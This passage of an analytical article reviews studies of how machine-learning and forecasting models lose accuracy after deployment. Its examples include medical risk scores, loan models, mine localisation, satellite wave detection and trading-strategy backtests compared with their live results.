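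A method of estimating forecast error can rank first and still be far off. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) tests ten neural-network designs on 11 datasets, with error scaled so that 1 equals the average error of a simple seasonal rule that repeats the value from the previous cycle. Estimates from an out-of-time test differed from the true later error by 0.109 on average. The models that the test selected had a true error of about 0.88, so the estimates were typically off by around an eighth.

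The test also underestimated the true error in 32% of cases, so its score was not a reliable upper limit on a model's error. In most other cases it overestimated the error, perhaps because Cerqueira and colleagues refitted each model on more data before the final check. The study checked these estimates only over a short hidden period, which began right after the available data ended and lasted four weeks for daily series and two years for monthly and quarterly ones.

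To imitate a growing business, the researchers also kept 30% of the series out of training, so that these appeared only in the hidden period. Models chosen with the ordinary out-of-time test, which uses later data from familiar series, then had an average error of 0.883, against 0.858 for models chosen by testing on later data from unfamiliar series. About 70% of that gap comes from a single dataset of 21 weather series, so its size is uncertain. When no new series appeared, the ordinary test led to better models (0.849 against 0.864). Similarly, a hospital network that tests a model on next year's patients at its existing hospitals learns less about how the model will perform at a hospital it is about to acquire.

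Choosing the best of many models is harder than estimating the error of one. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) used ten testing methods to choose among 50 forecasting models on each of 3,111 time series. The methods found the model that was best on later data only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random choice. But the chosen model's error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's. So a developer can usually trust such a test to find a good model, but has little reason to believe it is the best one.

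### How much performance decays

The best-known figure on decay, that 91% of models get worse with age, comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The paper applied four conventional methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network) to 32 datasets. These covered flight delays at 15 airports, waiting times at four hospital facilities, the share prices of 11 companies, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

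The researchers simulated 20,000 launches, each on a random date. They trained a model on the year of data before the launch and tested it again after a random delay, dT. Their measure of decay is

relative error = mean squared error at age dT / mean squared error at launch.

A value of 1 means no decay, and 2 means that the squared error has doubled. How much a doubling matters depends on how good the model was at first. If the outcome varies as much as before, a model that started with an R² of 0.9 falls to 0.8, which may still be useful, but one that started at 0.7 falls to 0.4.

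Vela and colleagues found decay in 91% of the 128 pairings of method and dataset, but they don't state how large a rise in error counted as decay. They included only pairings with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9 at training, and only datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome. The first condition is reasonable, since people rarely deploy a model that performs badly, but it may raise the figure, because some of those scores may have been high by chance and would tend to fall later. The second condition lowers the figure, because abrupt changes do happen in practice. Measuring squared error can also exaggerate decay. If a share price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error. The 91% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that any particular system will decay.

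The shapes of the decay curves are more informative. Some models stayed accurate for years, others slowly got worse, and some failed abruptly after a long period of accuracy. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression with the same training and test data stayed accurate throughout. Both would have passed an out-of-time test six months after training. In other cases, the typical error barely rose but the spread between good and bad outcomes widened, which an average score wouldn't reveal.

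Several curves also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, including some for flight delays and hospital waits, where the raw data had no obvious seasonal pattern. Testing such a model exactly one year after training would measure it at the best point in its cycle, so the time of year matters as much as the time since training. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger cycle and higher peaks of error than the same network trained on a full year.

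Vela and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model of a given age keeps its squared error below double the starting value. This estimate resembles a certificate of reliability, but the simulated launches overlap heavily, and drawing more of them from the Basel weather record cannot add data from outside 2010 to 2020.

Holzinger and Colletti tested more modern neural networks. One of their three archives contains 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to classify each student as male or female. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns such as edges and shapes, were about 93% accurate on the period their training covered but averaged about 79% on later years. The smallest plain network, which has no built-in information about how pixels relate to each other, fell from 69% to about 62%.

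The plain network lost half as much accuracy but was still far worse, so low decay is not a reason to choose a model with a poor starting score. The convolutional networks' lead did shrink as the gap between training and testing grew. The curves drew together and crossed, and at the longest gaps every model did little better than guessing. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the stronger networks had learned details specific to their period, such as hairstyles. They acknowledge that the networks also differed in size, which may explain part of the pattern.

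The second task was to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. Again, the models with the lowest error at first decayed the most. These models process words in order, and their error rose by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. The error of models that ignore word order started at about 0.76 and rose by between 0.075 and 0.089. Averaged over the later years, the two kinds of model had nearly the same error.

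The third task, sorting the abstracts of scientific preprints by subject, showed no such trade-off. Nearly all the models started with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.98 and lost around three points. One of the exceptions was DeBERTa-v3, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. It was the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews but lost 6.5 points on the abstracts. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose performance holds up over time on one archive will hold up on another.

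Ready-made models like DeBERTa-v3 also bring look-ahead into a replay. All of the study's text models used either such a model or word representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, even when the replay had reached only 2005. Similarly, some of the image classifiers "trained through 1950" relied on image models trained on modern photographs. These ready-made image models decayed less than the convolutional networks on the portraits, by 7.9 to 10.4 points, but part of that steadiness could come from their training on modern photographs. The networks trained only on the portraits don't have this problem.

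Medical researchers rarely test models on later patients. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) includes a survey of recent papers from two meetings of a conference on machine learning in health and from the journal *Radiology*. Of the 57 that trained or evaluated models, only one clearly split its data by time.

The study is part of a project that began with *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, by Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022). They built a replay tool called EMDOT, applied it to five medical datasets, and found that performance changed over time, sometimes abruptly. The tool compares models trained on all past data with models trained on a recent window. Recent data may resemble the future more closely, but a short window also has fewer patients. To separate the two effects, *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* adds a third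 kind of model, trained on a random sample of all past patients the same size as the recent window. The lender's table above also mixes the effects of data age and quantity, because the 2021 model was trained on both newer data and more of it than the 2019 model.

One of the medical archives, a set of US cancer records used to predict whether patients would survive for five years, shows how a shock can arise without any change in the disease. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* lists two tumour-size fields for lung cancer, one for 1988 to 2003 and another for 2004 to 2015. If a model were trained on data up to 2003, the tumour-size field it used would be blank from 2004 onwards. An out-of-time test on 2003 would not reveal this, although anyone who knew the fields were changing could predict it.

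A realistic replay of these records also needs a five-year gap between the training data and the launch, because survival takes that long to observe.

### Reliability as a trajectory

Average decay leaves out how unevenly performance moves. A bank that sets its interest rates by a model's forecasts may care as much about sudden jumps as about the average. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, therefore treat reliability as a path through time. For each year t, they record discrimination as the AUC, A_t, and calibration as the expected calibration error, C_t. The latter is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of cases. Over T years, they define volatility as

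V = [1 / (T − 1)] × the sum, from t = 2 to T, of (|A_t − A_t−1| + |C_t − C_t−1|).

If AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.03 in a year, that year adds 0.03 to the sum.

Volatility does not depend on how well a model performs or whether its performance is rising or falling. A model that guesses at random every year has an AUC volatility of zero. If AUC falls by 0.01 every year for eight years, the AUC part of V is 0.01, the same as if AUC had alternated between two values 0.01 apart and lost nothing overall. Rahman and Tabassum also calculate a version that counts only the years in which reliability gets worse, but that doesn't distinguish a lasting decline from a series of temporary dips either.

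The study tested the idea on about 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. It trained a model on the loans issued before 2010, then followed it through nine annual cohorts, from 2010 to 2018, under four policies: leaving the model alone, recalibrating it every year without changing its ranking of borrowers, retraining it every year on the previous three years of loans, and updating it only when measures of change crossed set thresholds.

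| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Updated when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration made the forecasts more accurate on average but less steady, probably because each correction fitted some of the previous year's noise. The triggered policy had the lowest volatility, with only one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. When volatility is measured only over the years in which performance worsened, yearly retraining did slightly better than the triggered policy (0.014 against 0.017).

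The differences in volatility are too small to rank the policies on nine cohorts, which give only eight year-to-year changes. Rahman and Tabassum estimated the uncertainty by drawing years at random, with repeats, and recalculating V each time. The 95% intervals overlap widely, from 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy and from 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. For the model that was never updated, the interval starts at 0.033, just above the observed volatility. This is probably because shuffling the years puts distant ones side by side, so a change that took seven years counts as a single jump.

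The triggered policy also had an advantage that no real lender would have, because the researchers chose its thresholds after trying 69 combinations on the same nine cohorts. They picked a combination that gave low volatility at a moderate cost, so the policy's score is a validation score.

The AUC of 0.661 for the model retrained yearly is probably too high, because its training data included outcomes that would not have been known at the time of scoring (look-ahead). To score loans from 2015, it was trained on the final outcomes of loans issued up to the end of 2014. The model that was never updated is largely free of this problem after the first few cohorts, and its mean AUC of 0.608 is not far above chance.

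### Extrapolating a decay curve

If performance decayed at a steady rate, developers could measure the rate in a replay and work out when to replace a model. The natural way to describe such decay is an exponential curve, in which a quantity loses the same share of its value every year. The quantity's half-life is the time it takes to fall by half. If the lender's model led an old scorecard by 0.08 in AUC, and that lead had a half-life of two years, the lead would be 0.04 after two years and 0.02 after four.

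Lee (2026), in *Predicting Factor Decay*, tested an extrapolation of this kind on US stock market factors, which are portfolios that buy one type of share and sell another. The value factor buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts and sells expensive ones, and the size factor buys small companies and sells large ones. Lee tested whether recent returns on the value factor helped to predict returns on the size factor, beyond what the size factor's own past could predict. A trading model might rely on such a relationship, and its disappearance would be concept shift. The study tracks the relationship itself rather than the accuracy of a frozen model.

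Lee measured the relationship's strength with an F-statistic, recalculated over rolling five-year windows. If there is no relationship, F averages about 1. In the 1990s it was above 60. Lee fitted an exponential curve to 19 windows ending by 2012, which gave a starting value of 77 and a half-life of 2.64 years. Lee then compared the curve's predictions with 11 windows ending between 2013 and 2024. The curve predicted an average F of 0.195, and the actual average was 0.127.

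The prediction was close, but it was very easy to make. With one window a year, the fitted curve had already fallen to about 0.7 by the last window Lee used to fit it, so it could hardly fall any further. Anyone who had looked at the data in 2012 and guessed that the relationship wouldn't return would have done about as well. The check confirms little more than that it didn't. A real test would have fitted the curve while the relationship was still weakening, say in 1999, and predicted the next five years.

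Lee's results suggest that such a test would have gone badly. Lee's curve for the whole record starts at 75 and has a half-life of 3.35 years, so it gives a value of about 27 for the window ending in 1999. But Lee reports values above 60 for windows ending before 2000 and below 2 for windows ending after 2005. That is closer to a sudden drop than to a steady decline, and a separate test in the study dates the main break to June 1998. Rolling windows can make a sudden drop look gradual, because for five years after a break each window contains some data from before it. A developer who fitted a half-life to data from the 1990s would have had no reason to expect the break.

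Lee examined 30 pairs of factors, and only seven showed even a loose exponential decline. The other 23 showed no systematic decay, so they had no half-life worth estimating. Four of the seven involved predicting the size factor, with half-lives of 2.4 to 4.1 years. Even for the value and size factors, the estimated half-life ranged from 2.64 to 3.57 years, depending on which windows and market conditions Lee included.

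Lee also trained models to predict which pairs would decay. In cross-validation, one of them put pairs in the right order of decay about 93% of the time, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only seven cases of decay to learn from. The predictions were right for six of ten held-out pairs. Always predicting "no decay" would have been right for 23 of the full set of 30 pairs.

The relationships that were strongest at the start were the most likely to fade, and initial strength was the best predictor of decay. Lee attributes this to regression to the mean, since an extreme value is usually partly signal and partly luck.

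## Measuring unchanged systems again after deployment

A replay can only include changes that someone has already recorded. For example, researchers can't use recordings from three old phones to test a model on a phone that isn't on sale yet. A more demanding check is to leave a finished system unchanged, wait, and score it on data that didn't exist when its developers built it. The developers can't have tuned the system to that data, even by accident, and the data reflects real changes in equipment, staff, patients or borrowers. But those changes happen together, so a drop in performance rarely has one identifiable cause.

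### Finding a location underground after 34 months

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested models that locate a person in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. Satellite positioning doesn't work underground, but minerals distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place. The distortions are about the same size as the sensor's errors, so the models use patterns in up to 14 seconds of readings taken as the person walks.

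Two people carrying three phones recorded eleven walks through a historic silver mine in Germany. For each stretch of readings, a model chooses one of 95 answers, nearly all of which combine a section of tunnel about 25 metres long with a walking direction. Platte and colleagues scored each model by its precision, which is the share of times it was right when it gave a particular answer, averaged over all 95 answers. Random guessing scores about 0.01.

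They first compared three ways of dividing the original recordings, using 112 model configurations with nearly identical settings in all three.

| Test recordings | Median precision | Median overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.992 | – |
| From a phone with no training data | 0.797 | 0.143 |
| From a person and a phone with no training data | 0.532 | 0.413 |

The last column compares each configuration with itself, so it doesn't equal the difference between the medians. The random split scored so well partly because the stretches of readings overlap. If each stretch has 700 readings and a new one starts at every reading, neighbouring stretches share 699, and most test examples have a near copy in the training data. All these recordings came from a single campaign, so the passage of time didn't cause the losses. An out-of-time test with the same phones and people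 could have failed to detect them.

The random split was also a poor way to choose inputs. Platte and colleagues compared eight representations of the magnetic readings, four of which included the phone's orientation. Those four had the highest median scores under the random split, in both the silver mine and a former uranium mine where they repeated the experiment. With a new phone or person, representations without orientation scored highest. In the uranium mine, adding orientation to the basic three-axis reading raised precision by 0.010 under the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and 0.174 with a new person. The models had probably learned how particular people carried particular phones. Comparing eight representations is enough to rule out strong agreement between the rankings, but not moderate agreement.

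After 34 months, one of the original surveyors walked through the silver mine again with an iPhone 16 Pro, which wasn't on sale during the first campaign. For the models that had never trained on this person's recordings, median precision with the best representation fell from 0.656 in the first campaign to 0.187.

About half of that drop is an artefact of the scoring. The surveyor could reach only part of the mine, so 53 of the 95 answers could never be right and counted as zero. Averaged over the other 42, precision was 0.422, against 0.024 for guessing. The remaining loss of 23 points is an upper limit on the loss caused by changes in the mine's magnetic pattern, because it also includes the effects of the new phone and of misplaced markers. The original markers were gone, so the researchers reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. Some answers scored as wrong may therefore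 be correct locations near a boundary that had moved, but many were too far off for that. In repeated trainings of two leading configurations, half of the wrong answers were at least four sections, or roughly 100 metres, away.

Leaving out the unreachable places can also hide a serious fault. One representation scored 0.355 on the 42 reachable answers, similar to several others, but 41% of its predictions pointed to parts of the mine where nobody had walked. Platte and colleagues therefore report the percentage of such predictions next to the precision.

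### Why the decision rests on the worst 5% of trainings

Training a neural network involves chance, so the same code and data produce a different model each time. A mine operator would install only one of these models, so Platte and colleagues trained each configuration many times and based their decision on the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the trained models exceed.

One configuration shows why the researchers used the 5% quantile instead of the average. Of its 77 training runs in the first campaign, 34 produced models that always gave the same answer, while the other 43 scored between 0.067 and 0.746. The average was 0.325, about 31 times the score for guessing, and it easily passed a test of statistical significance. But an operator who trained the model once would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless one. The 5% quantile was 0.0003, which reflects that risk. A test of the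 finished model would also catch a failure this bad, so the quantile matters most when nobody repeats the full test after retraining.

The rule approves a configuration if its 5% quantile is at least five or ten times the score for guessing, depending on the application, and if few enough predictions point to unreachable places. On the recordings made after 34 months, the stricter threshold was 0.238. The main candidate had a 5% quantile of 0.392 across 299 trainings, and another configuration, whose training data excluded the surveyor, had one of 0.416 across 71. Both passed, but at a precision of about 0.4, six in ten of the model's answers were still wrong, averaged over the places. A rescue team would need a standard based on the harm from wrong directions rather than on multiples of the score for guessing.

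The 5% quantile also misses rare failures. Another configuration usually scored about 0.94 in the first campaign, but 8 of its 282 trainings (2.8%) scored about 0.70, too few to affect the quantile. With fewer than 59 trainings, even the lowest score isn't a valid 95% lower bound for the quantile, for the same reason that it takes 59 years without a crash to rule out a yearly crash probability above 5%.

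This repetition adds no evidence about changing conditions, because all 299 models were tested on the same two walks, which together contain about 20 minutes of readings from one person and one phone. Platte and colleagues estimated how much the main candidate's result depends on the particular 42 answers and got an interval of 0.33 to 0.48, far wider than the spread between trainings. Two walks were too few for them to estimate how much results vary from walk to walk. The rest of the mine, which accounts for more than half of the original answers, has no later score.

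### A stable ranking with a failing threshold

Internal waves travel beneath the sea's surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water that radar satellites can detect. The Internal Waves Service uses a classifier to pick out likely waves in Sentinel-1 satellite images, and experts then check its picks. Only about one image in twenty contains a wave, so even a low rate of false alarms can waste much of the experts' time.

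In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) developed a new model for the service. The old model had a precision of 0.794 on test data with equal numbers of images with and without waves, but only 0.192 on the images that experts checked while it was in use. To test the new model, they therefore set aside 30,740 images, 5% of which contained waves. They fixed the alarm threshold in advance and scored the model on these images only once. Of its 1,371 alarms, 1,271 were real waves, a precision of 0.927. Its recall, the share of waves it caught, was 0.827.

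They then scored the same model on 11,843 other images that experts had checked within about ten days after the dataset was frozen. The AUC barely changed, from 0.993 to 0.987, but precision at the fixed threshold fell to 0.810. The false-positive rate, the share of wave-free images that set off an alarm, rose from 0.0034 to 0.010.

The effect on precision is easiest to see through the odds that an alarm is real:

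real alarms / false alarms = (share with waves / share without) × (recall / false-positive rate).

If 5% of images contain waves and recall stays at 0.827, the odds were

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.827 / 0.0034) = 12.8

in the original test, and

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.827 / 0.010) = 4.4

in the later one. Converting odds to precision gives 12.8 / 13.8 = 0.93 and 4.4 / 5.4 = 0.81, in line with the reported figures. So a threefold rise in the false-positive rate cut the odds about threefold, and false alarms went from one in 14 to about one in five.

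AUC hardly reflects this change because it gives equal weight to every pair of one image with a wave and one without. The extra false alarms came from only 0.66% of the wave-free images, so AUC would have fallen by less than 0.007 even if each of those images had moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But the difference was large for the experts, who see only the images above the threshold.

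Pinelo and colleagues recommend checking the threshold against recent images at launch and resetting it regularly. That would help, but it couldn't restore all the lost precision, because average precision, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, also fell from 0.944 to 0.890.

The ten-day check also covers only one short period, and its images are not a random sample of what the satellites record, because the experts' queue depends on the model's confidence. The researchers selected images by the date of the experts' latest verdict, not the date of the image. The fall in precision could therefore partly reflect a change in what the experts chose to check.

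The new model performed worse over a longer period of real use. Experts checked 41,906 images between 22 July and 28 August 2026. Precision was 0.794, recall was 0.669 and AUC had fallen to 0.933, so the ranking had deteriorated too. About 19% of these images contained waves, compared with 5% in the original test, which should have made high precision easier to achieve. The counts imply a false-positive rate of about 4%, roughly twelve times the original figure, but this rate applies only to the images in the queue, where difficult cases may be more common than in the full archive. The new model's precision in use was still far higher than the old model's, though lower than in the original test.

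### A health-system model through the pandemic

Precision can also fall because the event becomes rarer, even if the ranking and the share of cases caught stay the same. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs a national health system for US military veterans, uses a score to estimate each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The score's developers fitted the model to records from 2016, and the health system began using it in January 2019.

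In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed about 5.5 million patients a year. They recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 with the original coefficients, then checked what had happened to the patients by the following March. The 10% of patients with the highest scores counted as high risk.

| Date of score | Patients with an event | High-risk patients with an event (precision) | Share of events caught (recall) |
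|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

AUC remained stable, but precision fell by four percentage points. Because the high-risk group is always a tenth of all patients, precision equals recall times the event rate, divided by 0.10. If recall had stayed at its 2016 level, the fall in the event rate alone would have reduced precision to 14.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. A larger share of high-risk patients were now false alarms, even though the model was about as good as before at finding the patients who would have an event.

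Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals, but the timing suggests this is only part of the explanation. Most of the fall in events had already appeared in the 90-day outcomes for December 2019 scores. Those 90 days ended in March 2020, when US restrictions had only just begun. Changes in hospital practice or record-keeping may also have contributed, but the annual figures can't separate their effects from the pandemic's.

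Results differed for other hospital models. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) replayed records from two German hospitals and found stable AUCs and no surge in alerts during the pandemic. However, they cite a hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled. In another replay, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, AUC held up for six years while the average daily error in predicted beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

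A model can even appear to improve. The infection model in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) ranked patients slightly better during the pandemic than before. The researchers suspect that extra precautions prevented many infections acquired in hospital, so a larger share of the remaining infections were of a kind that was easier to predict. If so, the score rose because the mix of patients changed, and the gain might disappear when the precautions end.

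### When calibration slips first

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. The table compares AUC with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks matches the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

| System | AUC: validation → first six months → later | Calibration slope: validation → first six months → later |
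|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Risk from medical scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUC was still close to its original level. A hospital that watched only AUC would have noticed the decline late. Calibration doesn't always worsen before AUC does, as the system for medical scans lost three points of AUC in its first six months.

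Calibration tended to be worse when inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results that weren't ready when the model ran. Changes in patients' demographics were much more weakly associated with worse calibration. The link with missing inputs is useful for monitoring because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. It doesn't establish that missing data caused the decline, since other aspects of hospital routine could have changed at the same time. Kopanitsa also anonymized the systems, which makes the results difficult to check independently.

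### Credit scores through the pandemic

In lending, the pandemic changed both the inputs and the outcomes. Many borrowers could postpone payments, and government support helped others keep up. A Federal Reserve (2021) analysis found that borrowers with low scores also used less of their available card credit early in the pandemic, which probably raised their scores further.

In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) studied what this did to the Equifax Risk Score, using a random 5% sample of Americans with credit records. Among subprime borrowers, whom they defined as those with scores below 620, 12% of car-loan balances were at least 30 days overdue at the end of 2019 and 15.2% in the third quarter of 2023. To see how much of the increase came from people moving between groups, they recalculated the 2023 rates using each borrower's score from the end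 of 2019.

| Car loans, third quarter of 2023 | Share of balances: actual scores | Overdue: actual scores | Share of balances: 2019 scores | Overdue: 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| Near prime (620–719) | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Prime (720 and above) | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

The overall rate is the same either way because the loans are the same. Safer borrowers had moved out of the subprime group, and those who remained were more likely to fall behind. A lender that assumed that a score below 620 still meant a 12% rate would have been wrong, even though late payment across all car loans was much less alarming than the subprime figure suggested.

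However, the comparison probably overstates the pandemic's effect, because the fixed scores were almost four years old by late 2023, and old scores separate good borrowers from bad ones less well even in normal times. Driscoll and colleagues also kept the cut-off fixed but did not establish that Equifax left its formula unchanged, so their study is weaker evidence about an unchanged system than the health-system study.

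Some lenders took on more risk than the scores implied. According to Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 performed like those of borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points. This is concept shift, because the same score corresponded to a higher risk of late payment than before.

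Forecasts for whole portfolios failed more visibly. *Credit card loss forecasting* (2024) reports that many banks' own models made large errors in 2020. Barnes, Bopst and Driscoll (2025) reproduce the problem in *Predicting Credit Card Delinquency Rates* with a simple model fitted to US data from 2000 to 2019, where it explained 97% of the variation in the share of card balances that were overdue. Each extra percentage point of unemployment raises the predicted share by 0.45 points, so the model predicted a surge when unemployment jumped in 2020, but the actual share fell to a record low.

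From early 2023 to late 2024, the model predicted a rise of 1.2 points, close to the actual 1.25, but its predictions were 1.3 points too low on average. Fixing credit scores at their 2019 distribution raised the predictions by 0.85 points, closing about two-thirds of the gap. Checking only the direction of change would not have revealed this error, and a bank that used the model to decide how much money to set aside for losses would have set aside too little.

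Payment relief also limits what a test on pandemic loans can show. In a replay of US mortgage records, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) found default rates of 0.68% for loans from 2020 and 1.00% for those from 2021, close to the 0.83% to 0.89% for loans from 2015 and 2016. A model that did well on the pandemic loans could still fail in a recession without generous payment relief.

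### When a system changes its own data

Hospitals and lenders act on their models' predictions, which can change the outcomes later used to test the models. The mine models didn't have this problem, because nobody was relying on them when the surveyor returned and predictions don't affect a magnetic field.

Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would deteriorate without extra care. If the flags lead nurses to prevent 50 of those cases, the records will show 150 deteriorations, and the model's precision will appear to be 15% instead of 20%, even though its predictions were no worse. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the new version may learn that such patients are at lower risk and stop flagging some of them.

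The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Kopanitsa's sepsis system sent alerts to clinicians, and its measure of success was whether they diagnosed sepsis. An alert could prompt a test that led to a diagnosis clinicians would otherwise have missed.

The veterans' data allow a rough check for this kind of feedback. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, events as a share of all patients fell by 22% in the high-risk group and 21% among everyone else. If extra care for high-risk patients had caused the fall, the fall should have been concentrated in that group. The similar declines suggest a general change in hospital use, though the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently and hidden an effect of the score.

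In the satellite study, the model can't affect the waves, but it influences which images the experts check. The experts are less likely to see waves that the model scores very low, so its measured recall may be too high. The next model will also learn from these selected images. If the service knew each image's chance of being chosen, it could correct for the selection by reweighting. But the queue's fixed rules gave some images no chance, so Pinelo and colleagues can't correct the figures from July and August. They recommend building some randomness into future reviews. A lender could do something similar by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

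## Trading strategies: backtests compared with live results

Banks and asset managers sell trading strategies with fixed rules and a known launch date. Before launch, buyers have only a backtest, a record of how the rules would have performed on past data. After launch, each trading day adds a live result. Researchers can therefore compare backtested and live performance for hundreds of strategies, far more than the hospital and satellite studies could cover.

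Most of a backtest covers history that the designer could see while writing the rules. When a strategy does worse after launch, the drop is therefore mainly from in-sample performance to performance on new data, which an out-of-time test is meant to catch. The drop is evidence against out-of-time tests mainly when designers also looked at the later test period, tested on it repeatedly or used it to choose a strategy, which makes that period part of the backtest regardless of its dates.

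### Three earlier comparisons

Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth studied 888 trading algorithms that people had written and tested on past prices using Quantopian's platform, each with at least six months of later results. According to their abstract, which appears in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*, the Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later results.

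That figure sounds worse than it is, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio accurately. Luck alone gives a six-month estimate of the annual ratio a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true annual ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even those true ratios would explain only about 11% of the variance in six-month results.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez had longer records, for 215 strategies from 15 investment banks. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median strategy lost 73% of its ratio, according to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) adds that the backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. Only 18 strategies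 did better live than in backtests, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. To check that the 2008–2009 market crash was not responsible, the researchers repeated the comparison with only three years on each side of launch, and the median loss was still 62%.

Trading strategies from academic papers also perform worse on later data. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published stock-market anomalies, patterns in returns that a trader could exploit by buying one kind of share and selling another. They dropped 12 that performed poorly even on the original researchers' data. Among the other 60, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average after publication.

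In eight stock markets outside the United States, the Sharpe ratio of the same anomalies appeared to be about 90% lower. Much of that drop came from the smaller number of stocks. A portfolio of 500 stocks is less diversified than one of 4,700, so its Sharpe ratio is lower even if the anomaly is equally strong. The anomalies kept an average of 41% of their original ratio after a simple correction for the number of stocks, and 73% after a more elaborate one. The difference between the two corrections is larger than most of the effects that researchers want to measure.

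### Liu's study of 1,726 marketed strategies

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold to clients such as pension funds between 2009 and 2025. The average strategy had 13.7 years of backtested results and 5.6 years of live results, but Liu's main comparisons use only the six or twelve months before and after launch.

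Liu rescaled every strategy's return to a volatility of 10% a year, so that cautious and aggressive strategies count equally. A rescaled return of 4% corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

| Window on each side of launch | Return before | Return after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.6% | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Twelve months | 4.1% | 1.0% | −3.1 points |

Over twelve months, returns fell in all six asset classes, though the fall for interest-rate strategies (0.7 points) could easily be chance.

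Strategies with better backtests did only slightly better after launch. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, each extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with an extra 0.137 points in the year after, compared with 1 point if the advantage had carried over in full.

However, a slope of 1 was never realistic, because much of any strategy's lead in a single year is noise. At 10% volatility, luck moves a one-year return by about ten points in either direction. Liu used resampling to estimate how much of the advantage would disappear through noise and ordinary reversion alone. In a simplified version of the regression, the expected slope was 0.26 to 0.30 and the observed slope was 0.20. The backtests were less predictive than they would have been if nothing had changed at launch, but most of the gap between 0.20 and 1 comes from comparing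 single years.

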